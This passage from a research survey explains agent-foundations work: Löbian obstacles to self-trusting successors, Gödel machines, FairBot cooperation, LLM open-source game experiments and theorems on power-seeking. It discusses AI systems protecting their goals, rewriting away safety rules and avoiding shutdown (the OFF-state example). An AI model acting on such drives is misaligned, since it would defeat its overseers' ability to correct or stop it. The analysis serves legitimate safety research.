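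Even if the programmers find the carbon atoms in one model, the machine may later switch to a model without atoms. Researchers call this an ontological crisis, after a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc. Soares wanted a way to build models in which the label "covalent bond" would stay accurate after such a change.

People seem to manage to model a world that includes themselves. Soares describes them as starting in the middle, with things like rocks and other people, and adding deeper levels as they learn. Demski and Garrabrant point out that everything humans value seems to exist only in the higher-level models, which may be why people still care about their friends after learning quantum mechanics. A programmer couldn't determine from either observation what data structure to use.

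Some of Soares's readers thought that he had made the problem harder by assuming unlimited computing power. One argued that the crisis arises because AIXI looks for a single true model. A machine with limited resources, on this view, would keep several models at different levels of detail and switch between them, so it could go on using the one that contains carbon. It would still need to identify which arrangements of particles in the detailed model count as carbon in the coarser one. The reader expected AI developers to solve that problem anyway, because any generally intelligent machine would need the solution. This argument makes the crisis less dramatic, but nobody had specified the mapping between the models.

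Another reader thought that a diamond is a pattern in human minds. Programmers would therefore have to copy much of a person's world-model into the machine, the reader argued, and might as well give it a better goal. This reader also expected the best solutions to be approximations too complicated for formal analysis. Soares replied that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could have said the same about their ad hoc rules, before Pearl and others found a general theory of reasoning under uncertainty. The reader answered that Pearl's methods had replaced those rules in only a few fields, and that neural networks were now replacing them nearly everywhere.

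Neural networks make a partial answer possible. An engineer today could train one to recognize diamond and use its output to score predicted futures, without knowing how it represents carbon. The machine would search for futures that score highly, including any in which the network misidentifies something else as diamond, so this is another version of the reward channel.

The recent successors to AIXI also lack the missing step. In the games that Wyeth and colleagues study, rewards are part of what each player perceives, and Kusum's theorems are about predicting the next bit. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* predict their observations and their own actions. Such an agent could have a correct hypothesis about a universe that contains itself and many diamonds, but no procedure for finding the diamonds in it.

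## Can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does?

An agent that can rewrite its own program needs a way to judge the new program before adopting it. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would try to improve itself and would protect its goals from change. Suppose a system takes whatever action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. If it considers a rewrite that would make it care about something else, it predicts that the rewrite would lead to fewer paperclips and rejects it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the argument in 2012, treating preserving one's goals as useful for almost any final goal.

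This goal-preservation argument tacitly assumes that the agent judges the future by its current goals, not the ones it would have after the rewrite. A designer could build that in. The argument also assumes that the agent is able to tell which rewrites would preserve its goals. It could check a small change by comparing the old and new code line by line. But the successors in these stories are more intelligent than the agents that build them, and an agent that could predict everything its successor would do would have little use for it.

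### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a precise way to check rewrites. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the rewards, and whatever the programmers know about the environment. The searcher considers candidate rewrites until it can prove that making one now would yield higher utility than leaving the code alone. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may replace any part of the machine's code, including the proof searcher.

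If the machine left its code alone, it would keep searching and might later find a better rewrite. The proof that a rewrite is useful must account for this, so Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms, resources and initial search strategy. On the website Serious Science, he considers the worry that the proof seems to cover only the first rewrite, after which a new proof searcher might approve destructive changes. He answers that this is "fully taken care of", because the proof for the first rewrite must already account for that rewrite's consequences.

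Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, but he doesn't think this should worry anyone, since humans couldn't do much either if no proof existed. His theorem establishes how good a rewrite is if the machine makes one, but not whether the machine will ever find the proof it needs.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the most straightforward way of formalizing this.

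Let S be a formal system such as PA, and let G be the statement that the agent achieves its goal. The agent takes an action only if S proves that the action leads to G. The agent is deciding whether to build a successor that uses the same system and follows the same rule.

1. The agent needs a proof in S that building the successor leads to G.
2. It cannot predict which action b the successor will take. It knows only that S will have proved "if the successor does b, then G". Call this sentence φ.
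3. The agent therefore knows that S proves φ, but it needs φ itself.
4. To get from one to the other, it needs S to prove □φ → φ for every action that the successor might take.
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves □φ → φ only if it already proves φ. The agent would have to prove in advance that each of those actions leads to G, which is the work it wanted the successor to do.

The agent has no evidence against its successor and would take the same action if it found the same proof, but it cannot infer "my successor will be right" from "my successor will have a proof". In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the Vingean Principle, the requirement behind step 2. Under this principle, an account of trust must allow for a successor whose actions the agent can't foresee, so the agent must base its trust on more abstract knowledge of how the successor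 works.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes the same problem in a case where the machine does not rewrite itself. The machine builds an assistant to search for proofs in S, the formal system the machine itself uses, and the assistant reports a proof of a sentence A. The machine may act only once it has established A. Even though it knows that S proves A, it cannot conclude A from this, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line.

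A Gödel machine can still make a rewrite whose effects it can prove directly, such as replacing a slow subroutine with a faster one that always gives the same output. The obstacle arises when a rewrite's value depends on proofs that the new program has not yet found.

### How trust runs out

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. Let S₀ be PA, and let S₁ be PA plus, for every sentence φ, the axiom that if S₀ proves φ, then φ. Löb's theorem allows this because the added axioms are about proofs in S₀, not proofs in S₁. One can build S₂ from S₁ in the same way, and so on.

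An agent that uses S₃ can approve a successor that uses S₂, which can approve one that uses S₁, which can approve one that uses S₀. The agent with S₀ can build only machines that it can check without trusting their proofs in PA. A lineage that starts with S₁₀₀ reaches this point after 100 generations. Each agent can also prove less than its parent could. For example, it can't prove that its own system is consistent, which its parent could. The successors might be faster and have more memory, but a self-improving AI was supposed to keep its mathematical abilities, and this one would lose some with every rewrite. Its programmers would also have to guess how many rewrites it would ever need.

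### An unspecified number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented what they considered partial solutions to the problem of trust running out. One of them, due to Benja Fallenstein, adds to PA a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. New axioms state a weakened form of the claim that the system's own theorems are true. If κ is greater than 0 and the system proves some statement about κ, then the statement holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

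These axioms are safe to add. They are trivially true when κ is 0, so everything the system proves is true for κ = 0. The axioms are therefore true for κ = 1, so everything the system proves is also true for κ = 1, and by induction the same holds for every larger number.

Suppose each agent acts only if it has proved that there will be no explosion in the next κ steps. A parent that wants to build a successor first checks that the coming step is safe. After that step, the successor will act only if it has proved that the following κ steps are safe, and from the axioms the parent can conclude that the first κ − 1 of them are. Together with the step it checked, this gives the parent the κ safe steps it needs to build the successor. The successor can use the same argument about its own successor, and no generation needs a weaker system than the last. Since the proofs hold for every value of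 κ, there is never an explosion.

This approach restricts the goals an agent can have. An explosion happens at a definite time, but an agent that must press a button "eventually" never reaches a moment at which it has failed. If such an agent trusted its successors without limit, it could leave the button to the next one, since that successor will act only if it has proved that somebody presses the button. Every generation could reason this way, and nobody would ever press it. An agent using κ can't reason this way, because it can rely on its successors for only κ steps and κ might be 0. It can leave the button to a successor if the goal has a deadline, so designers would have to state open-ended aims as a series of deadlines.

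### Acting on less than truth

The designer could also let the assistant act when it proves "S proves A" as well as when it proves A. Weaver shows that this is not enough. The assistant might prove "either A is true or S proves A" without being able to prove either half, although both halves seem to justify the same action.

The patch also fails for claims about all numbers. Let A(n) be the statement that n is not the code number of a proof in S that 0 = 1. S can reason that if n is not such a code, S can prove this with a finite check, and that if n is such a code, S is inconsistent and proves everything. Either way S proves A(n), so S can prove "for every n, S proves A(n)". But if S is consistent, it cannot prove "for every n, A(n)", because that statement means that S is consistent.

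The designer also can't tell the machine to ignore the words "S proves" wherever they occur. For example, PA proves that if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent. Removing "PA proves" turns this into "if PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent".

Weaver instead calls a sentence assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. One may infer that A is assertible from A, but no axiom allows the reverse inference. The enlarged system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. The machine can now conclude that A is assertible from "either A is true or S proves A", because the conclusion follows from either half. If every A(n) is assertible, then so is the claim that A(n) holds for every n. The system can therefore prove that its own consistency is assertible, though not that it is consistent.

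The designer then lets the machine act on sentences that it has proved assertible. Weaver proves that if the axioms of the original system are true, the enlarged system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. But the machine can't use this result to justify its own rule, so somebody outside has to decide that assertibility is good enough to act on. The machine must also do without the law of excluded middle (that every sentence is either true or false) when it reasons about what is assertible.

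### Löb-safe logics

Philosophers and game theorists have their own formal logics of knowledge and belief, most of which take no account of Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, identifies four conditions that together produce the theorem for an agent's beliefs:

- The agent can consider sentences that refer to themselves.
- If she believes "if p, then q" and believes p, she believes q.
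- She believes every theorem of the logic.
- If she believes something, she believes that she believes it.

The standard logic of knowledge meets the last three conditions, with "knows" in place of "believes", and adds that whatever an agent knows is true. With self-reference, Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every sentence, including false ones. The standard logic of belief assumes that no agent believes a contradiction, but with self-reference it implies that the agent does believe one.

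Banning self-reference would prevent this, but game theorists need self-reference to define common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if it is true and everybody knows that it is common knowledge. Ahrenbach keeps self-reference and offers two logics with relaxed axioms. The fourth condition is the obvious one to relax in a logic of belief, since the second and third are standard there. An agent might then believe something without believing that she believes it.

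The sentence "I do not know this sentence" creates a further problem for knowledge. If the agent knew it, it would be true, so she wouldn't know it. She therefore doesn't know it, so the sentence is true. We have now proved the sentence, so by the third condition she knows it, which is a contradiction. This proof doesn't use the fourth condition, so a logic that keeps such sentences must also restrict either the rule that whatever she knows is true or the rule that she knows every theorem.

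An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of PA can't drop the fourth condition, because PA can verify its own proofs. These logics may describe people better than the standard ones do, but an agent that searches for proofs in PA would still face the obstacle.

### Trust by degrees

People rarely demand proof before trusting somebody, and an agent that maximizes expected utility doesn't need it either. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but Armstrong did not show that a probabilistic agent would trust its successor.

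Paradoxes remain for an agent that knows its own probabilities exactly. One arises from the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below one half". If the agent's probability were below one half and it knew this, it would be certain that the sentence was true. If its probability were above one half and it knew this, it would be certain that the sentence was false. So its probability must be exactly one half, and the agent must be unable to tell whether it is one half or slightly less.

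In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz turned this into a general scheme called probabilistic reflection. If the agent's probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does. It can therefore know its own probabilities to any precision, but not exactly. Demski and colleagues note that the system is not computationally feasible, though the loss of exactness seems minor.

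Logical induction, the market in mathematical sentences described earlier, can be computed, and it includes a form of self-trust. A logical inductor's current probability for a sentence, conditional on its later probability being above 70%, is at least about 70%. Otherwise a trader could profit from the predictable difference between today's price and the later one. But this guarantee holds only in the long run, so the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. It also covers only the same algorithm's later beliefs, whereas a self-improving agent may want to install a different algorithm. And an agent needs to trust its successor's choices as well as its beliefs.

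Demski and colleagues study trust in choices directly. In their definition, an agent at one moment trusts itself at another if it wouldn't prefer to modify its other self, given the chance. They prove results about this kind of trust for two versions of updateless decision theory. The proof is very short for the version that chooses a complete policy at the start. If payoffs depend only on how the agent behaves, any policy with self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it. But this agent makes all its decisions at once, so it never has to trust a later decision.

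The original version chooses one action at a time and can have good reason to distrust itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button on two occasions, with no memory of what it pressed before. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now, so it may end up with $5. It would do better to modify itself to always press green.

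Demski and colleagues prove that the agent has no reason to modify itself if it is free of such coordination problems and meets several other conditions. The agent must know the rule by which it will decide later, but not what it will do. Each modification can change its response to only one observation and must not force further modifications. The agent must also value its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew what the best choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this last condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they admit that the condition comes close to violating the Vingean Principle. So even without Löb's theorem, the agent can trust its successor only under conditions the prose argument never mentioned.

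Demski and colleagues would like to replace these conditions with logical induction, but it doesn't yet support a suitable version of updateless decision theory. One difficulty is that, to plan for its possible future states of belief, the agent needs probabilities for sentences that list all of its beliefs at a given time. Such sentences are far longer than any the inductor has yet assigned a probability.

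### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Bill Hibbard objected that problems of this sort come from the mathematics of infinite sets. Because the universe is finite, he proposed defining AI systems using only finite sets. An agent could then in principle settle any question about a finite machine in a finite world by checking every case, and it wouldn't need to trust anyone's proofs. But this takes a lot of computation, and an agent capable of it could also work out the best actions itself. An agent that can't check every case still needs a reason to trust its successor. If it looks for that reason in proofs of limited length, it may run into the version of Löb's theorem that Andrew Critch proved for such proofs.

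Other critics have pointed out that engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs, although no method works for every program. A defender of the research replied with the example of a person running as software who edits her own mind a billion times. If each edit had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining her values, she should expect about 1,000 edits to do so. The defender knew of no way to reach the necessary confidence except formal proof. This is a good argument for checking edits very carefully, but the checks need not involve the Löbian obstacle. She could keep one proof checker that she never edits and use it to compare each new program with a fixed specification. The obstacle arises only if she wants to replace the checker or rely on proofs she hasn't seen.

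Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, accept the obstacle and ask only for approximate trust in the successor over T steps. They describe a program that obtains its own source code by quining, simulates itself for at most T steps, evaluates the result and then rewrites itself. A program can carry out this check because the simulation always ends, but a successor that behaved well for T steps and badly afterward would pass. In the abstract, they state that the Gödel machine's guarantee of global optimality carries over to such programs. They later concede that these programs inevitably forfeit global optimality and approach it only as T grows without limit, which is the most a bounded check can support.

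Zhang and colleagues also prove that a program of this type can reach any other source code through some sequence of rewrites, so a safety rule in its code is not guaranteed to survive. They therefore want the limits stored where the program cannot write, and they want humans to be able to veto its changes and outsiders to audit them. The proof shows only that some sequence of rewrites would remove the rule, and a program whose goals included keeping the rule might never follow that sequence. Omohundro's argument relied on the AI to protect its own goals in this way, but Zhang and colleagues do not think safety can depend on the AI's judgment of its own rewrites.

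Current self-improving systems don't try to prove that their rewrites are good. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code around a language model, depends on external benchmarks and human-designed criteria. Such a system never meets the Löbian obstacle. The benchmarks measure how well a successor performs on their tasks, and a successor with different goals could get the same score.

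## Are stories about agents that predict each other consistent?

An agent that builds a successor can at least choose what the successor wants. In many other stories, the agents have separate goals and must predict each other, like the player and the predictor in Newcomb's problem. The assumptions such a story makes about one agent may contradict those it makes about the other.

### Two games in Newcomb's problem

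In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue that Newcomb's problem has this defect. Benford had worked with William Newcomb, the physicist who invented the problem, and reports that Newcomb would have taken only box B.

Let y be the agent's choice and g the prediction. One can factor their joint probability in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) · P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) · P(g)

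Both equations hold for any two variables. Wolpert and Benford's two characters, Fearful and Realist, disagree about which factors the agent controls.

Fearful thinks that the predictor's skill fixes P(g | y) and that the agent sets P(y). Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about each choice, and let q be the probability that the agent takes only box B. Her expected payoff is then

$990,000 · q + $11,000 · (1 − q)

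which is highest when q is 1, so she should take only box B.

Realist thinks that the predictor sets P(g) and the agent sets P(y | g). Since the agent doesn't know the prediction, P(y | g) must be the same whatever the prediction was. If p is the probability that the predictor expected her to take only box B, her expected payoff is

$1,000,000 · p + $1,000 · (1 − q)

This is highest when q is 0, whatever p is, so she should take both boxes. If p is one half, for example, taking both is worth $501,000 and taking only B is worth $500,000.

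The two sets of assumptions cannot hold together. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to decide, and the predictor is still right 99% of the time about each choice. The joint probabilities must be:

| | Takes both | Takes only B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted both | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Predicted only B | 0.005 | 0.495 |

The agent takes both boxes 99% of the time when the prediction is "both" and 1% of the time when it is "only B". Realist requires these two figures to be equal. If they were, the predictor's success rates for the two choices would add up to 100%, so they could not both be 99%. Wolpert and Benford prove that if the predictor is better than chance and equally accurate about both choices, the agent's choice can be independent of the prediction only if she is certain to take both boxes or certain to take only B. The conflict therefore doesn't require a nearly perfect predictor.

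A revised version, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), tries three ways to merge the games. Some combinations of strategies violate the laws of probability if each player may use the strategies from both games, or if the agent has Realist's strategies and the predictor has Fearful's. Giving the agent Fearful's strategies and the predictor Realist's reproduces Realist's game. Wolpert and Benford conclude that no single game contains both lines of reasoning, and that the question has a definite answer once someone specifies which game the agent is playing.

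Both one-boxers and two-boxers can reply that the story already settles this. A one-boxer can point out that the story specifies the predictor's accuracy but not that the choice is independent of the prediction. With the accuracy fixed, Realist must either take both boxes for certain or take only B for certain, and Wolpert and Benford note that taking only B then pays more.

A two-boxer can point out that Nozick set up the problem to exclude backward causation. Wolpert and Benford acknowledge that if Fearful's agent causally influenced the prediction, she would have to move before the predictor, which contradicts the story. A causal decision theorist also doesn't need Realist's claim that choice and prediction are statistically independent. Suppose half of all people have a one-boxing character, the predictor reads character perfectly, and people act out of character 1% of the time. These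 assumptions produce exactly the table above. An agent who treats her choice as evidence gets Fearful's figures, while one who treats it as an intervention, using Pearl's do operator, gets Realist's figures for a p of one half.

Both calculations come from one causal graph, so the story is consistent. Realist's position looks contradictory only because Wolpert and Benford leave causality out, and they present never needing the concept as a virtue. They are right that the story doesn't specify which calculation the agent should use. Functional decision theory (FDT) adds another option, in which an arrow runs from the agent's decision function to the prediction.

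### Perfectly rational players

Newcomb's predictor can ignore what the agent expects of her, but in most games each player must predict the others. Game theorists traditionally assumed that all players were perfectly rational and knew this about each other. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, complained that this assumption left many foundational questions open. He could easily name at least ten rival definitions of the right solution for games in which a move can reveal information.

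He also questioned backward induction, the method of working back from the end of a game that Shannon used for chess. A small game with two players, Anna and Ben, illustrates the difficulty:

1. Anna can stop the game, which gives her $2 and Ben nothing, or pass.
2. If she passes, Ben can stop, which gives him $3 and Anna $1, or pass.
3. If he passes too, Anna can stop, which gives her $4 and Ben $2, or pass, which gives her $3 and Ben $5.

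At the last step a rational Anna would stop, since $4 is more than $3. Ben would therefore stop at step 2, since $3 is more than $2. Anna can foresee this, so she stops at once and takes her $2.

This argument depends on what Ben would do if Anna passed at step 1. But it also concludes that a rational Anna never passes there, so Ben would have just seen her make a move he was certain she wouldn't make. If he then thought she had more than a one-in-three chance of passing again, he would do better to pass himself. Anna would then end up with at least $3, so passing at step 1 might have been sensible. We therefore can't work out what rational players do without knowing what a rational player would conclude from a move that no rational player makes. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore wrote that people by then generally accepted his claim that rational players might abandon backward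 induction after such a move.

Binmore's remedy was to specify how the players think. In the second part of *Modeling Rational Players* (1988), he explored what it would take to model them as computing machines. The machines could begin by exchanging their Gödel numbers, which amounts to showing each other their source code.

Even then, they could not all be perfect predictors. If two machines playing matching pennies each predicted the other correctly and picked the winning reply, the coins would have to both match and differ, so at least one machine must make a mistake or never finish. Repeated games have a related problem. When a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory, can carry out an opponent's strategy, a Turing machine can always find a best reply, but an automaton may be unable to. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* shows that making all the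 players Turing machines would not remove this mismatch. The players who learn about each other with reflective oracles avoid such problems only by sharing a device that no computer can fully implement.

### Superrationality

Some arguments about mutual prediction have held up better. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reports that Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players who knew each other to be rational should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. It quotes J. V. Howard's version, which compares the players to two good students who get the same answer to the same sum. As in the twin prisoner's dilemma, each player is bound to do what the other does, so each does better by cooperating. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality and thought it was enough for the players to know that they thought alike.

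The argument requires each player to ask what would follow if their shared reasoning reached a different conclusion. In the 1980s, Howard and R. Preston McAfee avoided this requirement by letting programs read each other's code. Each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The program can obtain its own code for the comparison by quining. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of the Howard–McAfee program are such a pair, but adding even a comment to one copy would make both defect.

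A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish. Barasz and colleagues use proofs. Their program, FairBot, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it:

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X cooperates with FairBot": cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The outcome is less obvious when FairBot plays FairBot. Each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, so one might expect both proof searches to fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom either got the answer wrong at first or reached the right one by an invalid argument.

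The two programs cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. Take two versions of FairBot, possibly written differently. Let A be the sentence "version 1 cooperates with version 2" and B the sentence "version 2 cooperates with version 1".

1. If PA proves A, version 2 cooperates, because this is the proof it looks for. Hence □A → B. In the same way, □B → A. PA can establish both facts from the programs' code.
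2. Suppose PA proves "A and B". It then proves A and proves B, so by step 1 both sentences are true. PA can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
4. Both programs therefore find the proofs they are looking for, and both cooperate.

In the five-and-ten problem, Löb's theorem led an agent to a proof that made it take the worse bill. Here it leads both players to the better outcome, because only a proof of cooperation can change their behavior.

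The pair is also a program equilibrium, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out to show in the same logic. In Critch's version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. If a player replaces FairBot with a program that defects, the other player's program will defect too, and the first player will get 1 instead of 2.

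FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so misses a chance to get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot looks for this extra proof in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

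### Searches that have to stop

Since a real program cannot search forever, Critch gives FairBot a limit of k characters per proof and shows that two copies still cooperate if k is large enough.

Critch first proves a version of Löb's theorem for this case. Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". The program's code guarantees that if p(k) has a proof within the limit, then p(k) is true. From this, Critch shows that p(k) has a proof for every k above some threshold. The proof fits within the limit because one general argument covers all values of k. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the length of k written out, which grows only with the logarithm of k. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, for example, k takes 333 binary digits to write.

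The result extends to programs with different code and different limits if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Each must also search further when its opponent's code is longer, and both limits must exceed some threshold.

Critch thinks this poses a challenge for causal decision theory. If two FairBots in separate rooms are about to print their answers, neither printout can affect the other, so a causal theorist might say that one of them should print "defect" and collect 3. But FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can get that outcome against it.

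FairBot doesn't work out what would happen if it defected, because its code contains no payoffs and compares no alternatives. The programmer makes the comparison in advance by asking how different programs would do against FairBot, and that question involves nothing logically impossible. The formal work therefore produces the cooperation that Hofstadter promised, but not an agent that reasons the way he described.

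Thinking alike isn't enough to make players cooperate, either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* studies FairBot's mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. By the same logic, two copies of CupodBot prove that they will defect, and so they defect, although Hofstadter's argument implies that identical players would cooperate. When FairBot meets CupodBot, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The outcome of that match had been an open problem, which the paper settles with a computer-checked proof.

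### What the cooperation requires

Researchers have therefore given formal agents the capacity for superrational cooperation, but under narrower conditions. Each program must receive the other's true source code and know that this code will run. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code one of the most artificial features of their setup. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma.

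The two programs' proof systems must overlap, but they need not be identical. Some system must support the Löbian argument, prove only theorems that both programs' systems also prove, and be able to verify that they prove them. Even systems that contradict each other can meet these conditions. For example, a FairBot that assumes PA is consistent will cooperate with one that assumes PA is inconsistent.

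The search limits also affect the outcome in ways that nobody fully understands. Suppose FairBot's opponent cooperates only because its own search failed. To cooperate in return, FairBot must prove within its limit that the other search fails, even though that search may be just as long. For some opponents, the outcome depends on how briefly a system can prove that it has no short contradiction, which is an open question.

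*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* also examines programs that have only partial information about each other. It proves that if each player can make its program take any action without changing the information the other program receives, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's experiments, cooperation generally increased as the programs had more information about each other.

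### When language models play

Language models can read and write source code, so researchers have begun to test them in such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and tested whether they could predict if each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the class names didn't reveal the strategy, and 84% when all the names in the code were scrambled. This is good accuracy for reading code, but FairBot's guarantee against exploitation depends on never accepting a false proof of cooperation.

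Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a model, Kimi K2, write programs that could read their opponents' code. The programs inspected that code most in the first of ten rounds of programming and much less in later rounds, when the model could revise its program after seeing its opponent's previous code and the results. None of the programs relied on formal proofs.

Other experiments use plain English instead of code. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) wrote nine strategies for a game in which one player either splits a sum equally with the other or keeps it all. A language model read both players' strategies and decided what each would do. The strategy with the highest total score, Mirror, shares with exactly those players who would share with it.

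When Mirror meets Mirror, its text allows both sharing and taking and favors neither. The judging model chose sharing, which Glass therefore attributes to the judge rather than the strategy. By contrast, FairBot's code determines what it does when it meets its copy, and Löb's theorem shows that it cooperates. Two other models agreed with the judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, so the judgments are fairly stable, but nobody has specified the procedure behind them.

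Some models also reason much as Hofstadter did. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. With no information about similarity, eight defected essentially every time. The models then received a score from 0% to 100% for how similar they were to the other player. Six went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and their written reasoning appealed to superrationality more often as the score rose. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often because it treated the other player's choice as fixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at the highest scores.

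The researchers also told five of the models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are unrelated to how anyone will play. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally ignored these scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

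## What became of the arguments about coherence and power when they were made into theorems?

According to one well-known argument about advanced AI, almost any capable agent will seek power. According to another, a capable agent will maximize expected utility, because others could exploit it if it didn't. The agents in both arguments only need to rank options and find the best plan in a fully described world, and a program can do both. When researchers turned the arguments into theorems, they mostly exposed unstated premises.

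### The case for power-seeking

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include improving themselves, protecting their goals, and amassing resources and computing power. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his website Self-Aware Systems, he predicted that such systems would make "every joule of energy, every atom, every bit of storage" serve their expected utility. Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers, and turns the whole planet into computers to do it.

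Nick Bostrom's 2012 version, the instrumental convergence thesis, became the standard one. He observed that some things would help an agent across a wide range of final goals and situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Later writers grouped survival, resources and most of Bostrom's other examples as forms of power.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called such arguments compelling but "primarily philosophical". They built an early mathematical model in which an agent divides its resources among separate regions of the world. Most later theorems build on a different model, which Alexander Turner and his co-authors developed.

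### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work with Markov decision processes. Such a process consists of a finite list of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy picks an action for every state. A simplified version of their main example has four states:

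```
start → OFF      (the agent stays in OFF forever)
start → A ⇄ B    (the agent can also stay in A or in B)
```

Suppose the agent wants the highest average reward in the long run. It should then go to the best state it can reach and stay there. If the rewards for OFF, A and B are 1, 2 and 3 in some order, there are six possibilities:

| OFF | A | B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
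| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases. The particular numbers don't matter. If a reward function favors shutting down, swapping the rewards of OFF and A produces one that favors staying on, so at least as many functions favor staying on as favor shutting down. When Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean this kind of count over all the ways to assign the same rewards to the states.

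In Pac-Man, for example, hitting a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can reach thousands of other lasting situations. Under most reward functions, a player who maximizes average reward will therefore avoid dying immediately, even though most of those functions are nothing like the game's actual scoring.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

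POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s. V\*(s, γ) is the total reward that an optimal policy collects from s onward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, OFF has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, because the agent can go from there to whichever room has the higher reward and stay in it.

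### What the theorems assume

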